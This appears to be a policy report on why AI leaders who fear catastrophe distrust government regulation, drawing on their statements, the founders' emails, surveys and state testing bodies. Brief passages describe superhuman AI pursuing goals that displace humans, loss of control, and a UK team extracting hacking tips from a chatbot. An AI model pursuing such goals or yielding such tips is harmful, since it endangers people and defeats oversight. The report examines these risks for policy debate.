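# Technology leaders who fear AI catastrophe yet distrust government regulation

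## Who these leaders are and why their two beliefs seem to conflict

Some of the people who build and finance advanced artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone or cause humanity to permanently lose control of events. A number of them have also opposed government regulation of AI, or asked for less than that fear seems to demand. Their views carry weight because a handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In this report, extinction risk means the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people. Catastrophe also includes a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control.

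### The people

Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started a rival, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In February 2025 he put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%, Pillay reports in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. Yet in July 2026 he wanted rival companies, rather than the state, to review new models before release. He thought the government should act only when a company was doing nothing about a known security problem, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could tell which models were safe to release.

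Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His statements on regulation have varied. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an AI regulatory agency. That November, in remarks collected by the journalist Garrison Lovely, he said that current models did not need heavy regulation and that the next couple of generations probably would not either. By July 2026 he was telling Congress he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

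Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and runs it. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. The figure combined the risks of models going wrong, people misusing them, conflict between states and a society that cannot cope, though people often misquote it as an estimate of extinction. For some years he favoured laws that only required companies to disclose information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explained that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers, but that the dangers had since become clear enough for binding regulation.

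Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He worries about keeping control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves, and about a race between companies and countries that leaves no time to understand those systems. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the US government would oversee. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market.

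Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, now heads Microsoft's AI division. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his warning that AI could become a "catastrophic threat to human civilization", made in a dispute with Anthropic over treating AI as if it were conscious. He says developers should not build what they cannot align, meaning what they cannot make reliably follow human intentions. In *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, Gao (2026) reports that he has also said people should not automatically regard regulation as bad.

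The other two do not run AI laboratories. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, was an early funder of research on the dangers of superhuman AI. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he granted that such dangers exist but was more afraid of a world government powerful enough to contain them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes extinction risk seriously and distrusts concentrated power in both states and companies. He favors defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people instead of restricting technology in general. Even so, in January 2025 he supported legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

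These seven leaders hold different positions. Thiel is the clearest example of a leader who fears AI and distrusts the state, and Musk also fit that description in July 2026. By then, Amodei and Hassabis had asked for rules that could keep a model off the market. Buterin's emergency measure would be more drastic than anything they proposed.

Other leaders can oppose rules aimed at catastrophic risk without contradiction, because they think the risk is small or imaginary. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error", because a machine has no motives. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told a New Yorker writer the same year that he had never worried about the technology, which was only "processing data". According to Lovely's collection, in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta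 described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the prospect of an AI overlord overhyped.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people signed it. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman, who then ran a start-up called Inflection AI, as well as Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of Musk's xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does not list Musk, Thiel or Buterin among the notable signatories, and it notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Two months earlier, Musk had signed an open letter asking for a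 six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

The statement is good evidence that four of the seven were willing to treat extinction as a serious possibility in public. It is almost worthless as evidence about regulation, because a signatory could oppose every AI bill in Congress without contradicting it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept it to one sentence because, as Gizmodo reported at the time, the experts did not agree on what to do, and he did not want a list of thirty interventions to dilute the message.

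### Forms of oversight, from weakest to strongest

Much of the confusion about who "supports regulation" comes from using one word for measures of very different strength.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company isn't legally required to keep. The leading developers made several such commitments to the White House, and Musk's plan for rivals to review one another's models would be another. If keeping the promise becomes expensive, the company can drop it with no penalty beyond embarrassment.

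A transparency law requires developers to publish their safety policies, test results or incidents, but not to get anyone's approval for a release. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American examples, and Anthropic and OpenAI have supported all three. A developer under such a law can still release a model it knows is dangerous if it has made the required disclosures.

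An independent auditor checks whether a company's disclosures are true and whether it follows its own policy. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have large developers hire an auditor every year. It would also eventually require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing office. The office could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

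Narrow licensing requires government permission only for models above a set level of computing power or capability. Amodei's June 2026 plan amounts to this. Outside testers would examine large models for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Hassabis would achieve much the same result through a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its members. He would base it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under a public regulator.

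A ban forbids an activity outright, temporarily or permanently. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

Binding regulation means rules set in law, with a public body that can punish a breach, so even the transparency law counts. The larger divide is between two stricter forms of regulation, audits and licensing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's close reading of OpenAI's plan, centers on that difference: OpenAI's evaluator cannot stop a deployment, while the government in Anthropic's scheme can. A chief executive can therefore truthfully say he wants mandatory federal rules while opposing any that could hold back his product.

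### The conflict, step by step

The suspicion that fear of AI and distrust of regulation do not fit together rests on a short argument.

1. There is a real chance that frontier AI causes a catastrophe.
2. The owners of the company responsible would bear only a sliver of the loss.
3. Harms that are vast and irreversible, and that fall mostly on outsiders, normally call for binding rules.
4. So whoever accepts the first step should want binding rules for frontier AI.

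The second step describes what economists call an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision. Lawsuits usually prevent some of this harm, since a company that expects to pay for damage takes more care. They cannot do so here, because a company can pay out no more than it owns and nobody is left to sue after an extinction. The third step is widely accepted outside the AI safety movement. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who describes himself as a techno-optimist, said in 2023 that "if what you're doing can kill a million people, right, it should be regulated".

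A company's interests can differ greatly from the public's. In an invented example, delaying a model by six months costs its developer $20 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, far less than US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The delay is then worth $8 trillion to the world, 400 times what it costs the company.

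If the company is worth $1 trillion and has 10,000 owners and staff, whose lives are counted at the same rate, together they have $1.01 trillion at stake. Removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is then worth about $1 billion to them, but the delay costs them $20 billion. The company gains only if the delay removes about two percentage points of extinction risk, whereas the world gains if it removes one chance in 400,000. Between those two thresholds, a company that follows its owners' interest will release the model, while the public would want it to wait.

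The example leaves out the harm that delay does to everyone else. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, six months matter, because roughly 30 million people die in that time. If the earlier model would have saved a tenth of them, the delay causes 3 million deaths, valued at $3 trillion, and the net gain falls to about $5 trillion. If it would have saved more than about a quarter, the gain disappears. The result also depends entirely on the delay making the world safer. If a rule put a more reckless developer ahead and raised the risk by the same 0.1 points, the $8 trillion gain would become a loss.

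### Where a reconciliation has to break the argument

Anyone who accepts the first three steps and sees nothing special about AI must also accept the fourth. A leader who wants to keep both beliefs must therefore reject a step or accept the conclusion only for some rules.

Huang and Andreessen reject the first step, but anyone who has named a 20% chance of annihilation cannot consistently do the same. According to several of Lovely's sources, Google co-founder Larry Page accepts that AI might replace humanity and dismisses efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". This amounts to denying that human extinction would be the loss other people think it would be.

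The second step would be doubtful if there were only one company, because its chief executive would die along with everybody else and so would have every reason to be careful. With several companies, each can expect the others to carry on, so its own restraint costs the full $20 billion and adds little safety. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition has driven much of their progress. For companies under one government, this is an argument for a rule that binds them all.

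Most of the serious disagreement concerns the word "normally" in the third step. Musk, who doubts officials' technical knowledge, claims that AI is an exception because the state cannot regulate it competently. Thiel claims that it is an exception because the power needed to regulate it would be more dangerous than AI itself. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump administration official, argues that a slowdown lets adversaries such as China catch up. Zuckerberg once made an argument about timing, saying that people built aeroplanes first and took care of flight safety afterwards. That comparison works for accidents that leave survivors to learn from them, but not for extinction.

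Amodei, Hassabis and, since 2026, OpenAI support only some rules. They would regulate a few developers of frontier models and leave everyone else alone. This position is consistent if the rules they accept could plausibly reduce the risk they describe. A leader who fears extinction but supports only disclosure requirements still has to explain how disclosure would prevent it.

The best place to start in judging one of these positions is the leader's sincerity. If the fear is only for show, there is no conflict to explain. The distrust may well be honest, since surveys have found it to be common among technology founders. The reader can then find the step in the argument that the leader rejects and ask whether the reasons hold up. The leader's alternative comes next, because someone who thinks law would fail still needs to explain what would work. Interests come later, since a person who profits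 from a conclusion may still be right about it. Conduct comes last, when it is clear what the leader has promised and what keeping the promise would require. Sacks applied that test to OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, after both had called for a slower pace. He dared them to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the companies under it.

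## Whether the fear and the distrust are sincere

The best evidence about whether a leader's fear is sincere dates from before the leader could use it to sell anything. In early 2015, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young start-ups.

### What they wrote before there was money in it

Altman set out his view that winter in two blog posts. *Machine intelligence, part 1* opens with the line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. A superhuman machine would not have to hate people to endanger them, he wrote, because most goals it might pursue could use resources that people are using now. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach the goal their programmers set in ways nobody predicted.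 He thought humanity might not be able to survive such a machine, and he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but assume it was remote.

The second post appeared in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, the rules might require developers to work on computers cut off from any network, to have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and to let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted this would stop anything except accidents, but thought it was worth trying. At the end he thanked several people for reading drafts of both posts,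 "especially" Dario Amodei.

Altman expressed his distrust in the same post. He believed that technology was often over-regulated, and he wanted rules that slowed innovation as little as possible. He thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust so completely that only a new agency could do the job. He still supported regulation because he thought human survival was at stake. He also rejected the worry that rules would let another country take the lead, because he thought a little regulation would not erase American companies' head start.

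Blog posts are written for an audience, so private correspondence is a better test of sincerity. Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made years of the founders' emails public. In an email dated 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk he had been considering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded that almost definitely no one could. If it was coming anyway, he wanted somebody other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and said it would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it.

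A month later Altman was more tactical. In an email of 24 June, which The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reproduces from Musk's complaint, he described a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation. He also planned to hold back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, then release it as his thoughts on what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

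A generous reading is that a warning may carry more weight from people who are building the technology, and Altman did expect more people to support the letter once it was out. A less generous reader will notice that he thought human survival called for regulation but treated its timing as a matter of publicity, though even this reading does not have him inventing the danger.

The emails also show that these founders could say one thing in public and another in private. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent complained to Musk that he and Altman kept praising open-source AI in interviews. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, then told his colleagues that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation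 on the forum LessWrong, contains no email from 2015 or 2016 that similarly describes the danger of AI as merely a useful story. Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and Musk wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Altman wanted the support of Musk, a very rich man who was already warning the public about AI, so he had a reason to sound worried in front of him. But his first post came out about three months before the May email.

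Much of the fear in these emails is about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals people at all kinds of tasks. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be terrible because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the company structure he was demanding could make him the dictator. This is a real fear of catastrophe, but it differs from the one in Altman's first post, where the machine itself is the threat. Fear of who might control AGI also gives people a reason to build it before somebody worse does.

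### The theory that extinction talk is marketing

Old emails cannot show why a chief executive talks about extinction once he has a product to sell. Many critics think he does it for business reasons. A company that warns its technology could overpower humanity is also telling investors how powerful that technology is. The warning also draws attention away from the errors and harms of the company's current product and toward a machine that does not exist yet.

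It may also shape the law in the company's favour. Joanna Bryson, who works on the ethics of AI, made that case in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023), drawing on a text Altman wrote with two co-authors. They had asked governments to oversee superintelligence but to leave models below a "significant capability threshold" free of burdensome licences and audits. Bryson took this to mean that nobody would check whether OpenAI met the basic standards expected of any other business, while governments helped the company and its backers keep a cornered market. In her view, OpenAI was asking for rules on an imaginary machine to escape regulation of its existing systems.

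Bryson's version is better than most because she argues from what OpenAI proposed, which did exempt products that people were already using. But someone who sincerely believed that only far more capable systems could kill everyone would have drawn the line in much the same place, so we can't tell from the threshold whether its author was sincere or cynical.

Garrison Lovely tested the theory that talk of extinction sells AI in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in December 2024. He reasoned that if the theory were true, the people with the most AI to sell should be talking about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, and Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Yet Musk was the only current head of a technology giant who had said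 explicitly that AI could end humanity.

The others mostly behaved like Huang, Zuckerberg and Bezos, who had all dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders about the benefits and did not mention extinction. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation and did not answer the question. Lovely found exceptions in Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai, who told CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

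Lovely repeats a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. If Metz is right, the head of a large AI developer privately thought that talk of extinction would hurt business by attracting regulation.

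This refutes the idea of an industry-wide campaign, but it does less to clear the start-ups of exaggerating the danger. In 2023 OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors and kept its best models closed, so it could have gained from a fear that would only hurt an established advertising or chip company. A reader commenting on Lovely's essay similarly suggested that differences in market strategy might explain who plays up the danger.

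For the start-ups, the better evidence is what their founders said early on and a message Lovely received from an employee at one of the leading companies. The employee had discussed the question in private with "basically everyone relevant" and found that the concern was usually genuine. One anonymous insider's account is weak evidence by itself, but together with the posts and emails from 2015, it is enough to reject the claim that these founders made up the fear to sell a product.

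The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain why Altman and Amodei toned down their warnings just as they had more to sell. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct and that the world was heading for its best days ever. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is job disruption. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay about how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

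Lovely thinks that as their companies grew, founders came under new pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and that the threat of regulation probably mattered most. He argues that by 2024 the founders no longer needed talk of doom to attract money or engineers, if they ever had. That year OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, and the governor vetoed it. Lovely concedes that the founders may simply have changed their minds as they watched AI develop. He thinks they would be wrong to take comfort from ChatGPT's obedience, because it does not prove that anyone could control a superhuman system.

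A founder who became less afraid had an honest reason to want less regulation, but one who was still afraid and kept quiet was understating a danger to the public while lawmakers decided what to do about it. That would be a worse deception than the exaggeration described by the marketing theory. The public record does not show which explanation is right, but it does give readers grounds to trust what these men said in 2015 over anything they have said since, whether they now describe the danger as greater or smaller.

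### Where the distrust of regulation comes from

Altman's remark that technology is often over-regulated expressed a common opinion among people like him. The best evidence is a survey by Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives on Crunchbase, a technology industry database. They ran small trial surveys on some of these people, then registered their predictions before the main survey. In the last week of February 2017 they approached a separate group of 4,245, of whom 691 (16%) answered. Excluding 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents left 603. Most were millionaires, and a typical respondent ran a technology company with about 100 employees.

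In the same week, the researchers surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties, many of them among the top 1% of givers, and 1,636 members of the public. About 4% of the public sample, or roughly 70 people, were millionaires.

The founders were mostly Democrats, and 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Most favoured higher taxes on people earning over $250,000 (76%) and over $1 million (83%), and 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. 74% wanted trade unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

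Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to choose among four statements about whether government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
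| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats (public) | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans (public) | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires (public) | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Nearly four in five founders rejected tight regulation, but most of those who did also wanted to tax the rich. They were not libertarians in the usual sense. Only 23.5% said they would like a government that provided nothing but defence and policing, a smaller share than among ordinary Democrats.

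To test whether founders oppose regulation because they would have to obey it, the researchers asked about industries in which the founders had no stake. They asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% called Uber's pricing fair and 96% called the florists' pricing fair, though the founders had nothing to gain from defending florists. About six in ten Democrats and Republicans among the public called the florists' pricing unfair. Founders were also about as keen to see public-sector unions weakened (72%) as private-sector ones (76%), though only private-sector unions could cause them much trouble.

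In another experiment, the researchers varied the wording of the claim that government regulation of business does more harm than good. Founders agreed more when the question named the technology industry and less when it named banks or drug companies. Democratic donors did the same, so the pattern may not reflect self-interest. On a four-point scale, the gap between technology and banking was 0.78 points in both groups. It was half as large among Democrats in the general public, so comparing founders with donors makes the founders look somewhat less self-interested than comparing them with those Democrats would.

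Founders leaned slightly towards saying that regulation of business in general does more harm than good, but they leaned the other way when asked about banks or drug companies. Failures in those industries can ruin or kill people who never chose the risk. A founder who thinks the same is true of frontier AI could support strict rules for it without contradicting anything he said in 2017.

The researchers also surveyed students at Stanford University in 2018 to see whether these views come before the career. Among computer science students, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, almost the same share as among the founders, compared with 39% of biology students. Broockman and colleagues conclude that people who go into technology already tend to admire markets and entrepreneurs. They accept that the students may have been thinking of their future interests, and they do not claim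 to have proved causation.

The study is good evidence that distrust of regulation is common and sincere among technology founders, but weaker evidence about the leaders of AI companies. The researchers asked about taxis, unions, drones and data, but not about catastrophe, and they did so years before most founders had any reason to think about licensing AI models. The head of a 100-person company may also think differently from the head of a frontier laboratory.

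Running a business may also create the distrust. *The Politics of Small Business Owners* (Malhotra, Margalit and Shi, 2025) uses a survey to compare 701 current and former owners of American businesses that had applied for pandemic relief loans with 1,586 people who had never owned a business. On a scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, owners with employees were almost 18 percentage points closer to the Republican end than non-owners, or 10 points after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. Owners who worked alone were no different from non-owners. The employers' lean to the right disappeared when the researchers adjusted for attitudes to regulation.

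People who took over an existing firm were at least as Republican as those who founded one, which suggests that the kind of person who starts a business doesn't explain the pattern. Owners were also more individualistic and more willing to take risks than other people, but neither trait predicted which party a person supported. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that having to comply with regulation, especially as an employer, moves owners to the right. But only 0.32% of the people they invited took part, and they call their work descriptive, not proof of cause. Some owners may have been Republicans first and adopted the party's view of regulation afterwards.

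The two studies differ over where the distrust begins, but both could be right about a technology founder. He may start out favoring markets and then spend years dealing with rules that he experiences mainly as paperwork. An employer sees what a rule costs him every month but rarely sees the accident it prevented. The founder's distrust would then be sincere and based on real experience, but mostly experience of what rules cost.

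### Sincere and convenient at once

The founders' emails include an unusually frank example of how sincerity and self-interest can mix. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship. In the same message, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions during the negotiations. They said they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI because they thought their shares were good enough.

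Brockman's private notes from the same year support the same conclusion. In a passage the judge in Musk's lawsuit quoted when she sent the case to trial, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI objects that Musk picked out snippets that read very differently in context, and a jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). The email is stronger evidence because the two men volunteered it. They do seem to have been afraid, but for a time, whether they acted on that fear depended on money.

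A reader can therefore set aside the charge that these leaders are only pretending to fear AI or distrust the state, but still has to answer their arguments. A founder who has disliked taxi rules since college may sincerely dislike licences for AI models, and may never have asked whether the two are similar. He is also likely to find the case against licensing more convincing if a licence would delay his product. But what Musk stands to gain does not affect whether he is right about officials' competence.

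## The case that government cannot regulate AI well

Musk's doubt about officials is one of several reasons leaders give for expecting even a well-meaning state to regulate frontier AI badly. Leaders who make these arguments do not deny the danger. Most of the arguments depend on the word "normally" in the third step of the conflict. Vast harms to outsiders may normally call for binding rules, but perhaps not when the regulator is ignorant, slow, timid or aiming at the wrong thing.

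### What officials know

In the July 2026 interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes, Musk told *The Economist* that someone in government who "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would struggle to judge a release. He is right that AI companies hold the knowledge. They keep much of what they learn about their models secret from competitors, and IFP, a Washington think tank, describes briefings to policymakers as rare and sanitised. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company kept it from the public. Weeks later, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to it.

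But governments can hire people who understand the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million of public money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and one team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

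It did this on civil service pay. Below the senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. IFP assumes almost the same salary for technical staff at the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI plan asks of it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would establish the centre in law, thinks it needs about $100 million, but his bill provides $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST, the centre's parent agency,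 lists a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027.

The centre has problems besides money. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still joining, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Fall resigned in July. By then Senator Budd's office (2026) had written to the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing test results. The centre did not stop publishing entirely, since NIST lists its assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June, after those reports first appeared. But in November ABC News carried two former officials' account that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

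The American case shows what happens when a government gives its testers little money or political support. Governments can do the work, since British officials on similar salaries are doing it. Musk's argument therefore fails as a claim about governments in general, though it has some force against the American government as it stands.

The British institute is weak because it has no legal right to see anything. Companies do not tell it how they train their models, and they can stop sharing the models themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month the White House reportedly wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British saw them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review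 before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October the UK's AI minister said that early access would continue (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over access among ten gaps in British regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

Anyone who objects that officials know too little should therefore support paying for technical staff and giving them a legal right to examine models. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for the American centre. Amodei proposes that either a government agency or private testers inspected by the government examine every large model. Musk, who complained most directly about officials' ignorance, instead asked for the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks and for rivals to review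 one another's models.

Officials' ignorance also matters less when a rule is cheap. In the invented example at the start of this report, a six-month delay that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points was worth $8 trillion. Suppose officials are so incompetent that a rule has only a one-in-ten chance of achieving that reduction. If the rule requires a test that costs $1 billion and causes no delay, its expected benefit is still $800 billion. If the rule instead imposes the six-month delay, and an earlier model would have saved lives valued at $3 trillion, it needs nearly a two-in-five chance of success to be worthwhile. Incompetence is therefore a reason to prefer cheap rules, such as compulsory testing, but not a reason to have no rules. This calculation assumes that a failed rule does no damage beyond its cost.

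### The speed of law

Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. Musk considers even six months a long delay. If they are right, a law may come after the harm it was meant to prevent.

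European lawmakers have already struggled to keep up with AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules later, and they began to apply only in August 2025.

But a legislature can leave the technical details to an agency, giving it standing powers and letting it choose the tests, as Congress has done with aircraft. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second of two fatal crashes, without waiting for a new law. It had also let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first crash, so an agency that has the power to act quickly may not use it. The British institute needed six days for Mythos, which suggests that skilled testers can keep up with AI companies even if parliaments can't.

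The slowness of lawmaking is a reason to pass a general law early, before anyone knows exactly what it will have to stop. Amodei now holds this view, and he fears that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind. Leaders who cite that slowness as a reason to have no law have to explain how Congress would move faster in an emergency.

Someone who mainly fears being stuck with outdated rules could ask for them to expire. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, recommends this in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), an assessment of an essay that Amodei published in January. Amodei did not include an expiry date among the measures he listed in June. But if Congress is as slow as he thinks, a useful rule could lapse while its members are still arguing about the replacement. Requiring the agency to review its rules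 every year would carry less risk.

### Rules that fix on the wrong thing

In the January essay that Frazier assessed, Amodei warned that fast progress makes it "very easy to set rules about the wrong things". He had seen this happen at Anthropic, whose safety policy sets out requirements for future models. With a rigid list, he says, 95% of the effort is likely to go into requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy, which was one reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California safety bill of 2024.

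The clearest example is a rule that depends on how much computation a developer used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations such as multiplications. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

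Regulators like these numbers because a developer can estimate them before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. More computation has also generally produced more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would take only 10^25 by early 2026, and an unchanged threshold would miss the newer model.

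DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed how far below the line a strong model could fall. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The next month DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with relatively little further training. On mathematics and coding tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

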